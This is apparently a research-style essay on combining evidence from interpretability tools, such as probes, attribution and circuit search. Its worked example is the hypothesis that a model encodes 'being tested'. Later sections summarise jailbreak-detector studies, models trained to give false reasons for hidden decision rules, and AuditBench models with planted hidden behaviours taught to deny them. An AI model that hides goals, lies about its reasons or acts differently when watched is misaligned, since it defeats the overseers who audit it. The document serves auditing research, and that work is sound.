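Medical researchers often have to assess diagnostic tests without a perfect test to compare them against. Many use a **latent-class model**, which assumes that every patient belongs to one of two hidden classes, "diseased" and "healthy". The researcher finds the class sizes and test error rates that best reproduce how often each pattern of test results occurs. An interpretability researcher could try the same by running three tools on thousands of unlabelled conversations, with "H true" and "H false" as the hidden classes.

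The data can determine the unknowns in such a model only if they supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three yes-or-no tools produce eight patterns of results, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data supply seven numbers. If the tools are conditionally independent, there are also seven unknowns: how often H is true, and two error rates per tool. With only two tools, there are three numbers for five unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different rates of disease, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. The tests must be independent given the disease and have the same error rates in both populations.

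Benchmark questions and ordinary requests are not suitable as the two populations for H if a probe reacts to exam-like layouts. Such a probe will give more false alarms on benchmark questions, which violates the requirement of equal error rates.

Allowing for dependence between two of the three tools raises the number of unknowns to nine, while the data still provide only seven numbers. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) note in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* that classical methods need results from at least four different tests to account for dependence. With fewer tests, a Bayesian can still calculate an answer, but however many cases there are, prior beliefs about the error rates have to supply the information missing from the data.

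The running example shows that assuming independence can make such a model badly wrong. Suppose the investigator has unlimited unlabelled cases, H is true in 20% of them, and attribution and the circuit search are dependent as described above. We can solve for the latent-class model that assumes independence.

| | Correct value | Latent-class estimate assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| How often H is true | 20% | 26% |
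| Probe: positive if H is true, and if false | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.68 and 0.33 |
| Attribution: the same | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.94 and 0.10 |
| Circuit search: the same | 0.60 and 0.10 | 0.71 and 0.02 |
| Combined ratio for three positives | 21 | 735 |
| Probability of H after three positives | 84% | 99.6% |

The estimates in the last column reproduce the frequencies of all eight patterns exactly, so no amount of further data from these three tools would expose the mistake. Attribution and the circuit search often agree because they share errors, and this agreement raises their estimated accuracy. The probe's estimated accuracy is too low because it often disagrees with the other two, even though it is the only tool whose errors are separate. The hidden class in the fitted model is partly "H is true" and partly "the gradient estimates are inflated".

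Dependence doesn't always cause this much error. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated an outside factor that affects two tests, and found that ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias, even when the factor had a moderate effect. Where there was bias, adding a term for the tests' covariance worked well. The error correlations in the table above, 0.41 when H is true and 0.5 when it is false, are higher than many pairs of tools would have. But researchers may not know how strongly their own tools' errors are correlated. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) points out that it is not always clear whether tests are conditionally dependent.

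A related approach gives each kind of test its own hidden variable. Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang, in *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, observe that tests based on different biological phenomena measure different things, each of which is only an indicator of the disease. Two tests for the same phenomenon can be dependent even among patients who all have the disease. Similarly, two probes may both measure whether the model encodes "this is a test" and only indirectly whether H is true.

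### When a second supportive argument lowers confidence

Adding a second line of evidence that supports a claim can reduce confidence in it. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found this in a simplified belief network for the claim that a software safety system fails less than once per thousand demands. One argument is that the system passed thousands of tests without a failure, but this relies on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. The other argument is a formal verification that the program matches its specification, and it depends on the specification being right.

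Using the two arguments together often lowers the chance that the claim is false. In one example, that chance was 12% with either argument alone and 4.5% with both. This is still about three times the 1.4% we would get by multiplying the two 12% chances as though they were independent.

In another example, the verification did harm.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Probability that the specification is wrong |
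|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 tests with no failures | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

In this example, few systems are perfect, so fewer than 1% would pass verification against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that every system would pass against a wrong one. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one, so a pass makes it much more probable that the specification is wrong. If it is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, and the 10,006 clean tests then provide almost no evidence about the system.

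Verification still helps when it is the only evidence, because a system that passes against a correct specification is almost certainly perfect. But the tests had already removed most of the doubt about the system's reliability, so adding the verification mainly raised doubts about the specification.

Littlewood and Wright concede that experts may never hold beliefs like the ones in this example, such as near-certainty beforehand that the specification is correct. They also looked for the opposite case, in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowers confidence, but didn't find one. However, in a single argument with a different set of beliefs, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because after so many successes it became plausible that the oracle was missing failures.

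The same thing can happen with an interpretability tool. Suppose an investigator runs an attribution method on several similar prompts to test the hypothesis H that the model's answers to them depend on a representation of being tested. When the method works, each prompt independently has an 80% chance of giving a positive result if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false. There is a 1% chance that a bug makes the result positive on every prompt.

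| Prompts, all with positive results | Probability of H | Probability of the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 3% |
| 4 | 90% | 11% |
| 10 | 74% | 32% |
| 20 | 35% | 81% |

The first four positives raise the probability of H, and each later one lowers it. Sixteen positives out of 20 would be much stronger evidence for H than 20 out of 20, because the four negatives would rule out the bug and raise the probability of H above 99.99%. An investigator who left the bug out of the Bayesian model would become more confident in H with every positive.

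### Experiments that compare the methods

The preceding examples establish what can go wrong in principle, but not how much the choice of method matters in practice. The best evidence comes from Pathfinder, the program for diagnosing lymph-node disease. In a 1988 experiment, Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, gave three methods the same expert's probabilities and the same descriptions of biopsies:

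- Simple Bayes assumes that the findings are independent given each disease.
- The odds-likelihood method also assumes that they are independent given the absence of each disease, as certainty factors do.
- A naive Dempster-Shafer method treats the probability of a disease given a single finding as the mass on that disease.

The experiment used 26 cases. Heckerman dropped two because the expert found the observations confusing and simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method had given every disease a probability of zero. The expert's own probabilities and views about the harm of each possible mistake determined a preferred diagnosis for each of the remaining 24. The expert also rated each method's probabilities from 0 to 10 without being told which method had produced them.

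| Method | Preferred diagnosis | Expert's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 of 24 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 of 24 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 of 24 | 0.03 |

These results come from one field of medicine and one expert, who had also supplied the program's knowledge. They aren't a fair test of Dempster-Shafer theory, because the naive method counted each disease's prior again with every finding and left a disease's score unchanged when a finding ruled it out. Heckerman suspects the second flaw did more harm.

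In five of the 24 cases, the expert preferred the odds-likelihood probabilities to those from simple Bayes. Heckerman attributes this to the program overlooking some subtle dependencies among the findings, which made simple Bayes overconfident. The odds-likelihood method overcounted the same evidence, but its additional false assumption tends to even out the probabilities of competing diseases, which partly hid the error.

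The developers had dealt with the obvious dependencies by merging findings. For example, the size and distribution of dead tissue are closely related, so the developers combined them into one finding with four possible values. An investigator can merge the results of two overlapping tools in the same way, as in the table of four joint results above.

A later comparison, in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991), gives more direct evidence about modelling dependence. It tested Pathfinder III, which used simple Bayes, against Pathfinder IV, which used a belief network that included dependencies among the findings. The test covered 53 cases, and the expert again did not know which version was which.

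| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's average rating | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Preferred diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss from wrong diagnoses | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |
| Time spent on structure | 8 hours | 43 hours |
| Time spent on probabilities | 35 to 40 hours | 39 hours |

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The difference in losses comes from only a few cases, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The difference in ratings is much less likely to be due to chance. Heckerman put the benefit at about $6,000 per patient, based on what the expert would pay to avoid a small risk of death. At that value, the benefit would cover the cost of the extra work after three patients.

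Heckerman looked at the 12 cases in which Pathfinder IV's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points. Modelling dependence contributed to the improvement in eight of them, but only three improved because the pathologist had entered findings that depended on each other. In the other five, the expert had given better probabilities because the questions were more specific. For example, the expert might be asked about the colour of certain cells given both the disease and the type of cell, instead of the disease alone. The other improvements had different causes, including what the expert had learned since the earlier version. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of modelling dependence, although Pathfinder III had the advantage of more testing and refinement.

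Simulations allow a cleaner comparison, but they need a standard of correctness. In work from the mid-1980s, Wise and Henrion (*A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, 2013) used the maximum-entropy distribution as that standard, which adds as little information as possible to the probabilities in the rules. They tested several methods on 11 rules about accidents in a nuclear reactor, where a score of 1 meant a perfect match to the standard and 0 meant random guessing. On the intermediate steps, assuming independence scored 0.70 and MYCIN's rules scored 0.09. But on the final diagnoses, independence scored 0.12, below MYCIN's 0.23. Wise and Henrion call these results "primarily illustrative", since they come from four tests of one set of rules.

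In a follow-up, *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise (2013) tested six methods on 36 small examples. Assuming conditional independence gave the best worst-case score, 0.64. The worst score for MYCIN's rules was 0.52, on an example where conditional independence held exactly. When Wise corrected MYCIN's failure to respond to evidence against a rule's premise, its worst score dropped to 0.01, because that flaw had been cancelling out another.

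These simulations favour conditional independence partly because they use maximum entropy as the standard, and maximum entropy also tends to treat two pieces of evidence as independent when the rules contain no information about how they are related. The simulations therefore can't show that the assumption is safe for tools that share errors.

### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured how often a circuit search gives a false alarm after attribution has given one, so any single figure from a belief network, such as 84%, depends on a guess about that rate. Treating the two tools as independent also requires a guess, since it sets the rate at exactly 0.1, which is one of the least plausible values for tools that use the same gradients.

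The investigator can also check which guesses affect the posterior most. If the dependence is not negative, the circuit search's hit rate after a positive attribution must be between 0.6 and 0.75, and varying it across that range changes the posterior only from 82% to 85%. The false-alarm rate must be between 0.1 and 0.5, and varying it across that range changes the posterior from 95% to 81%. It would therefore be sensible to use any remaining effort to measure the false-alarm rate, on cases in which H is known to be false.

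The probabilities in these models don't seem to need great precision, just as MYCIN's certainty factors didn't. According to Heckerman, Pathfinder's expert could rarely reproduce a probability to more than one significant figure, yet the program usually reached the preferred diagnosis. In the running example, any false-alarm rate that rounds to 0.4 gives a posterior between 82% and 86%.

The objection is much stronger when it concerns the network's structure. Littlewood and Wright worked out their results algebraically, and they warn against naive trust in belief networks that have only been run numerically, because numerical runs could easily have missed the strange cases. A missing node can also matter more than an imprecise probability. Suppose an unforeseen cause makes all three tools positive in 2% of cases where H is false, and the network's probabilities are otherwise correct. The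 probability of H after three positives is then 74%, not the 84% that the network gives. To detect such a cause, the investigator would have to run all three tools on several hundred cases where H is known to be false, and check whether triple false alarms occur more often than the 2.4% that the network predicts.

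## Averaging and fitted weights

The methods so far combine likelihood ratios, but tools and analysts often report probabilities instead. If they all started from the same known prior, the investigator can recover the ratios. In the running example, the circuit search alone raises the odds of H from 0.25 to 1.5 (a probability of 60%), so its ratio is 6. But two analysts may have used different priors without stating them, or may have looked at some of the same results. In either case, the simplest way to combine their probabilities is to average them.

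### Two kinds of average

The **linear pool** is a weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w1 × P1 + w2 × P2 + … + wn × Pn

The **logarithmic pool** is a weighted average of the log odds:

log odds = w1 × log odds1 + w2 × log odds2 + … + wn × log oddsn

In both methods, the weights add up to 1. If there are more than two hypotheses, the logarithmic pool raises each person's probability for a hypothesis to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the pooled probabilities add up to 1.

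In the running example, the three tools used separately give H probabilities of 42.9%, 50% and 60%. With equal weights, both pools give 51%.

The pools differ more when a report is close to 0 or 1. If one analyst says 1% and another says 50%, the linear pool gives 25.5% and the logarithmic pool gives 9%. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and divides almost all the probability equally between the other two. Another does the same after looking under the second bed. Together, their observations make it almost certain that the monster is under the third bed. The linear pool gives the third bed a probability of 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 95%.

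The logarithmic pool does well here because each person's evidence only eliminates possibilities. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, identify restrictive conditions of this kind under which the logarithmic pool matches the full Bayesian answer. A probe with false alarms doesn't meet these conditions, because its evidence doesn't eliminate any possibilities.

### What the pools preserve

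*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early research on pooling expert opinions. Much of the theory consists of stating conditions that a good pool should satisfy and working out which pools satisfy them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains the main results.

When there are at least three possible states, linear pools are the only pools that satisfy two conditions. The pooled probability of a claim should depend only on the individual probabilities of that claim, and if everyone has the same probabilities, the pool should keep them.

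They must also use the same weights for every claim. In the earlier three-state example, an investigator might want to trust the probe about whether the model encodes the concept and an intervention about whether the model uses it. A positive probe gives "not encoded" a probability of 14%. A successful intervention alone gives "used" 64% and "unused" 9%. Taking each figure from the more suitable tool gives probabilities that add up to only 87%.

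With a linear pool, the result also depends on whether analysts update on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose two analysts put H at 10% and 50%, and both then learn of a result with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they average first and then update, they get 63%. If they update first and then average, they get 55%. The logarithmic pool gives 57% in either order.

Neither kind of pool always preserves independence unless it copies one person. Suppose one analyst thinks that the probe and attribution each give a false alarm in 10% of cases where the claim is false, another thinks 50%, and both consider the errors independent. Their equally weighted linear pool gives a 30% chance of a false alarm from each tool and a 13% chance of one from both, rather than the 9% that independence would imply. This seems right to me, because if the pessimistic analyst is right about one tool, they may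 well be right about the other. Dietrich and List also question whether a pool should preserve accidental independence.

In later work, Dietrich and List study pooling opinions about premises instead of about every claim, which can change the result considerably. Suppose H requires two independent premises: that the model encodes "this is a test", and that later layers read that part of the activations. One analyst gives the premises probabilities of 90% and 20%, and another gives them 30% and 90%. Their probabilities for H are therefore 18% and 27%, which average to 22.5%. Averaging the premises first gives 60% and 55%, which makes the probability of H 33%, higher than either analyst's own figure.

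### When averaging is too timid

Averaging makes sense when people have the same evidence and disagree about what it means. If three analysts study the same attribution graph and put the probability of H at 40%, 50% and 60%, then 50% is a reasonable summary, because they all share one piece of evidence.

Averaging makes much less sense when each report contains evidence the others lack. Neyman gives the example of two people forecasting whether a coin will land heads, when every possible bias is equally likely. Each sees the coin land heads once and therefore says 2/3. If they saw the same flip, 2/3 is correct. If they saw different flips, the correct answer is 3/4, but averaging their forecasts still gives 2/3.

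In the running example, the average of 51% is far below the 94.7% for independent tools and the 84% for the case in which attribution and the circuit search overlap. It is even slightly below 52%, the lower limit calculated earlier for any non-negative dependence between the tools. An investigator who started with the circuit search would put H at 60%, and averaging in the probe's positive result would reduce this to 51%, even though that result supports H.

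Averaging whole distributions has a related problem. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), linear pooling tends to increase their spread.

Multiplying the three posterior odds instead of averaging them counts the prior odds three times, because each posterior already includes them. In the running example, the product is 0.75 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.125, or only 53%. Dividing by the prior odds of 0.25 twice corrects this and gives 18, or 94.7% as before. Dietrich and List derive the same correction for n people with a shared prior, dividing by the prior n − 1 times. Without the correction, three worthless tools that each leave H at 20% would together lower it to 1.5%, just as worthless tools changed the answer with certainty factors.

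The corrected product still relies on conditional independence. Dietrich and List say neither averaging nor multiplying is right when people share some evidence but not all of it. A full Bayesian would treat the reports as data and calculate how probable they are under each hypothesis, but Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find and agree on such a detailed model in practice.

### Extremizing

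**Extremizing** is a compromise between averaging and multiplying. The investigator averages the reports and then moves the average closer to its nearest extreme. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show how the best amount of extremizing depends on the overlap between the forecasters' information.

Moving towards the nearest extreme means moving away from 50%, which can be a mistake if the prior is something else. Suppose the prior is 20% and the logarithmic pool is 40%. The evidence favours H, but doubling the pool's distance from 50% in log odds would lower the answer to 31%. Neyman recommends moving away from the prior instead, and doubling the distance from the prior gives 64%.

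We can write this version as

log odds = log prior odds + w1 × log L1 + w2 × log L2 + … + wn × log Ln

where L is the likelihood ratio that each report implies. If the weights add up to 1, this is the logarithmic pool of reports that share the prior. If every weight is 1, it is Bayes' theorem for independent evidence. The table uses equal weights for the three tools in the running example.

| Total weight | Combined ratio | Probability of H | When this total is right |
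|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 51% | The reports rest on the same evidence |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 68% | Roughly, if the tools' errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 81% | |
| 2.14 | 21 | 84% | Attribution and the circuit search overlap as described earlier |
| 3 | 72 | 94.7% | The tools are independent |

The total weight means the same as Clemen and Winkler's equivalent number of independent tools. Neyman cites research on real forecasts in which a total weight of 2 worked well. That would be nearly right for the overlapping tools here, but only because of the invented rates.

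The weights don't have to be equal, and they can be negative. Neyman works out the best weights for normally distributed scores with a known pattern of correlations. Suppose tool B separates true cases from false ones half as well as tool A, relative to the noise in its scores, and the tools' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 1.67 for A and −1.67 for B. B's score mostly measures noise that it shares with A, so subtracting it makes A's score more accurate.

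### Fitting the weights

If the investigator has cases with known answers, they can estimate the weights without modelling the overlap. The usual method is logistic regression, applied to the tools' scores instead of to activations:

log odds of H = b0 + b1 × s1 + b2 × s2 + b3 × s3

The tools' scores are s1, s2 and s3, and the fitting procedure chooses the b's that make the known answers most probable. It fits all the weights together, so a tool whose scores mostly duplicate another's gets less weight than it would if fitted alone.

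I calculated the weights this would give in the running example with unlimited data and the overlap between attribution and the circuit search. Each weight below is the change in log odds (natural logarithms) when a tool's result goes from negative to positive.

| Tool | Correct weight if all three were independent | Fitted weight with the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.04 | 3.07 |
| Attribution | 2.77 | 2.08 |
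| Circuit search | 2.60 | 1.48 |

The fit gives less weight to the two overlapping tools and leaves the probe's weight almost unchanged. After three positives it gives H a probability of 85%, close to the correct 84%. It is less accurate on rarer combinations. If the probe and circuit search are positive and attribution is negative, it gives 42% instead of 60%, because a positive circuit search is stronger evidence after a negative attribution, and a fixed weight for each tool can't reflect that. Adding a term for attribution and the circuit search both being positive would fix this, but it would also add another number to estimate.

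Even the simple version needs a lot of data. With 200 labelled cases, 40 of them true, the circuit search's estimated weight could plausibly range from 0.3 to 2.6, so the investigator could hardly rule out independence. With 1,000 cases, the range would narrow to about 1.0 to 2.0. When data are scarce, equal weights may be safer. *Combining forecasts* (1989), a review of the forecasting literature, reports that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. Neyman also warns that sophisticated pools often overfit.

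The constant b0 also depends on how common true cases were in the training data. If researchers calibrate on equal numbers of models with and without a planted behaviour, the correct probability after three positives is 95% in that set. To apply the fit where the prior is 0.2, the investigator has to add log(0.25), or −1.39, to the log odds, which brings the probability back to 84%.

### When the cases change

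Like error rates, fitted weights may not carry over to new kinds of prompt. Suppose the new prompts all look like exam questions, and the probe's false-alarm rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9. A positive probe result now provides no evidence, so the correct probability after three positives is 64%. The fitted formula still gives 85%, and you couldn't detect the error from the three scores alone.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-9B that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French, because the feature responded mainly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

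Simple signals sometimes generalize better than fitted combinations. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) describes fitting logistic regressions to attention patterns in speech models to detect output that the audio doesn't support. On data like the training data, the best regression for one model had an F1 score (which accounts for both misses and false alarms) of 0.56, and the best measure of the model's uncertainty scored 0.50. On noisy speech, the uncertainty measures did better than the regressions.

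An investigator should therefore test the fitted formula on a kind of case that wasn't used to fit it, such as a different planted behaviour. Holding out random cases of the same kind wouldn't expose this weakness.

### What another signal adds

A combination can perform well even if one of its signals contributes nothing. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that good results from hidden states (activations), alone or in combination, don't show that these states add anything to signals from the output. To test whether a signal adds anything, the investigator has to compare the best combination that includes it with the best one that doesn't.

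Kantamneni and colleagues made this kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained five standard types of probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations for each. For every task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then added probes built on sparse autoencoder features to the options and repeated the process to see whether the results improved. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test, comparing the added probes to a new arrow for an archer who already has several.

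The new probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. This can happen because adding options makes it more likely that the selected one did well on the validation data by chance. When training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced, the new probes were selected on up to 40 tasks, still with no meaningful average improvement.

The choice of baseline mattered too. The sparse autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of tasks when they could use every token in the prompt and the standard probes could use only the last. Giving the standard probes a good way to use every token cut this to 8.7%.

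This experiment selected one probe per task, so it doesn't directly test fitted weights. However, Kantamneni and colleagues also report that they couldn't design combinations with sparse autoencoders that consistently beat combinations without them. This isn't very surprising, because a sparse autoencoder computes its features from the same activations that the standard probes read, so it can make information easier to find but can't add any.

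Combining layers may help for a similar reason. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) studied probes for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in three models of about 7 billion parameters. Nearly all the signal lay along one direction, shared by a band of neighbouring layers. Combining those layers worked as well as using the best single layer, so an investigator does not need to know which layer is best, but the layers are not independent pieces of evidence.

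Long lists of signals can also be misleading. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), two attention measures accounted for over 88% of feature importance in a detector with 18 signals. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding groups of attention features one after another generally improved detection. The gain credited to each group depends on the order, because a group added late gets no credit for information that an earlier group already supplied.

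Combining signals is more likely to help when they come from different sources. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared activation probes with a model's confidence in its own output. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.76 for confidence. They suggest that the two are complementary, since a probe can raise a warning before the model starts its answer, but they did not test a combination. If both scores are normally distributed, combining them would raise the AUROC to about 0.79 if their errors are independent, but the probe would add nothing if their errors have a correlation of 0.58. The separate AUROCs don't measure this correlation, so we can't tell from them how much the probe would add.

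*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give dangerous information despite its safeguards. One detector was a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, and the others were separate language models that read the conversation. A weighted average of the log odds from the probe and one of these models missed substantially fewer attacks than either alone, while averaging two of the separate models helped only modestly. This may be because the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated with the scores of the model it was paired with than the two separate models' scores were with each other.

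The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to measure the benefit, which tends to exaggerate it. But equal weights did almost as well, so the exaggeration is probably small. The version they later tried on real traffic used weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the other model.

Those weights add up to 1, which would usually be too low when each of the two signals adds information. The low total does no harm in a filter, because the researchers set the blocking threshold afterwards, and doubling every score along with the threshold would block the same conversations. But an investigator who has to report a probability for H needs the right total weight as well as the right balance between the tools.

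## Whether extra tools improve conclusions

Researchers usually can't check a conclusion about what happens inside a model the way they can score a jailbreak detector against known attacks. One way around this is to train a behaviour into a model and see whether an investigator finds it. Running the investigation with and without a tool then shows how much the tool adds.

### Hidden decision rules

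In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. One set of models were given ten fields describing a car, such as price, colour and fuel economy, and decided whether to buy it. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after their answer, a third learned to give a false one, and the rest learned to give none.

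The investigator was another language model, GPT-5.1. It was given ten descriptions with the studied model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool for the same ten, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A different model then applied the guessed rule to 90 new descriptions. The table gives the percentage of answers that the guessed rule predicted correctly.

| What GPT-5.1 had besides the ten examples | Model gives no reason | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
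|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP attribution | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP is a form of attribution that modifies how gradients pass back through the network. The logit lens converts activations at intermediate layers into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. To get an explanation, the researchers started the model's reply with its answer and "because", then let the model continue.

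Only the two attribution methods helped in every column, by about 3 to 6 points. When the model gave true reasons, asking the model worked better than any tool. The value of a tool also depended on how many examples GPT-5.1 already had. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's advantage in the first and last columns grew from about 4 points to 10.

Better analysis of the same examples could help as much as a tool. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that generated thousands of decision trees, kept those consistent with the ten examples, and took a vote. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three columns, about the same as GPT-5.1 with plain gradients, without using any information from inside the model. But it had an unfair advantage, because it was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree.

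### Reading the decision or only the task

To find out why some tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score for every field and analysed what made the scores vary. A useful score should be high when the field is part of the hidden rule, whereas a useless one might always be high for "condition" and low for "colour", whatever the rule.

| Method | Variation explained by which field it is | Further variation explained by the field's value | Further variation explained by whether the field is in the rule | Average AUROC for detecting fields in the rule |
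|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 0.85 |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unusual features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.51 |
| Sparse autoencoder, gradient-ranked features | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.50 |

The first three columns cover the five fields with two possible values, and the last covers all ten. Attribution tracked the decision, while the logit lens and the unusual sparse autoencoder features mostly tracked the task. This is another case where a tool can decode information that the model may not use. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoders had AUROCs of about 0.5, so a high score from either was hardly any evidence that a field belonged to the rule.

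The sparse autoencoder results may partly reflect how the researchers scored them. They counted how often a field appeared in the written descriptions of active features, so they could have missed a useful feature if its description was poor. They also used an autoencoder that someone else had trained before the hidden rules existed. Mixing ordinary text into the models' training, which might have kept their activations closer to those the autoencoder was trained on, didn't help.

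The planted models may also have been poor test subjects. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the released Pando models they tested scored only 86% as well as the original Gemma model on general conversation. They retrained 80 of them with the same rules by a gentler method, which restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless planted quirks, the logit lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's general knowledge. These correlations suggest, but don't prove, that part of the logit lens's poor results comes from how Zhong and colleagues trained the models.

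### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can improve predictions:

0 ≤ gain in the best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the **conditional mutual information** between the tool's output and the model's answer. It measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average, for someone who already has the ten examples, any explanation from the model, and the new description. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss has 0.69 nats of uncertainty.

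The proof starts with an ideal investigator who gives "yes" a probability of p and guesses the more likely answer. The guess is right with probability 1/2 + |p − 1/2|. A tool can raise this probability only by changing p, so the average gain in accuracy can't exceed the average change in p. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average change to √(I / 2).

A tool can provide information without improving accuracy. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 80% based on the examples, and the tool changes it to 90% half the time and 70% the other half. The tool then provides 0.032 nats of information, so the limit allows accuracy to rise by up to 13 points. But the gain is zero, because the best guess is "yes" every time. An investigator who has to report a degree of confidence would still benefit, since 90% and 70% may justify different decisions. Accuracy scores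 like those in the first table don't measure this benefit.

We can apply the same limit to a second tool by counting the first tool's output as evidence the investigator already has. If the second tool always repeats the first, I is zero and so is the gain. If the second tool adds 0.005 nats, it can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

An extra tool can't worsen an ideal investigator's conclusions, because an ideal investigator can ignore a useless tool, but a real one may not. Circuit tracing seems to have made GPT-5.1 slightly worse in two of the three columns, though the differences are small enough to be chance. The circuit tracing output was so long that the researchers had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens.

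### An automated search for better combinations

All the figures so far are for single tools. To see how much better an investigator could do, Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours improving the method. The agent started with a combination of plain gradients and the model's own explanations, and tried 78 variants. It developed them on car-buying models that gave no reasons, and the researchers then tested the result more widely.

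| Test models | RelP alone | Final combination |
|---|---|---|
| Car-buying, no reasons | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| Other decisions, no reasons | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| All decisions, false reasons | 78.7 | 79.5 |

The final combination used RelP, the model's explanations, and simple candidate rules that a program had derived from the examples. It was only about one to two points better than RelP alone, mostly within the margin of error, though it was somewhat better at naming the right fields. The agent also tried sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, attention weights and probes, and discarded them all.

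Even the small gain isn't clearly due to combining signals, because the agent also rewrote GPT-5.1's instructions, for example by telling it to start with a simple rule and check it against every example. One of the improvements came from that change of wording alone.

The instructions could also cause mistakes. In one test, the three fields with the highest attribution scores were the three in the hidden rule, but GPT-5.1, the investigator, used only two of them in the rule it wrote. That rule fitted most of the examples and was right on 75% of new descriptions.

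### Investigators with a choice of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because the investigator doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. One behaviour is flattering every user, and another is secretly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in total, and taught them all not to admit their behaviour.

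The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set.

| Extra tool | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
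| None | 35.5% |
| Making the target continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

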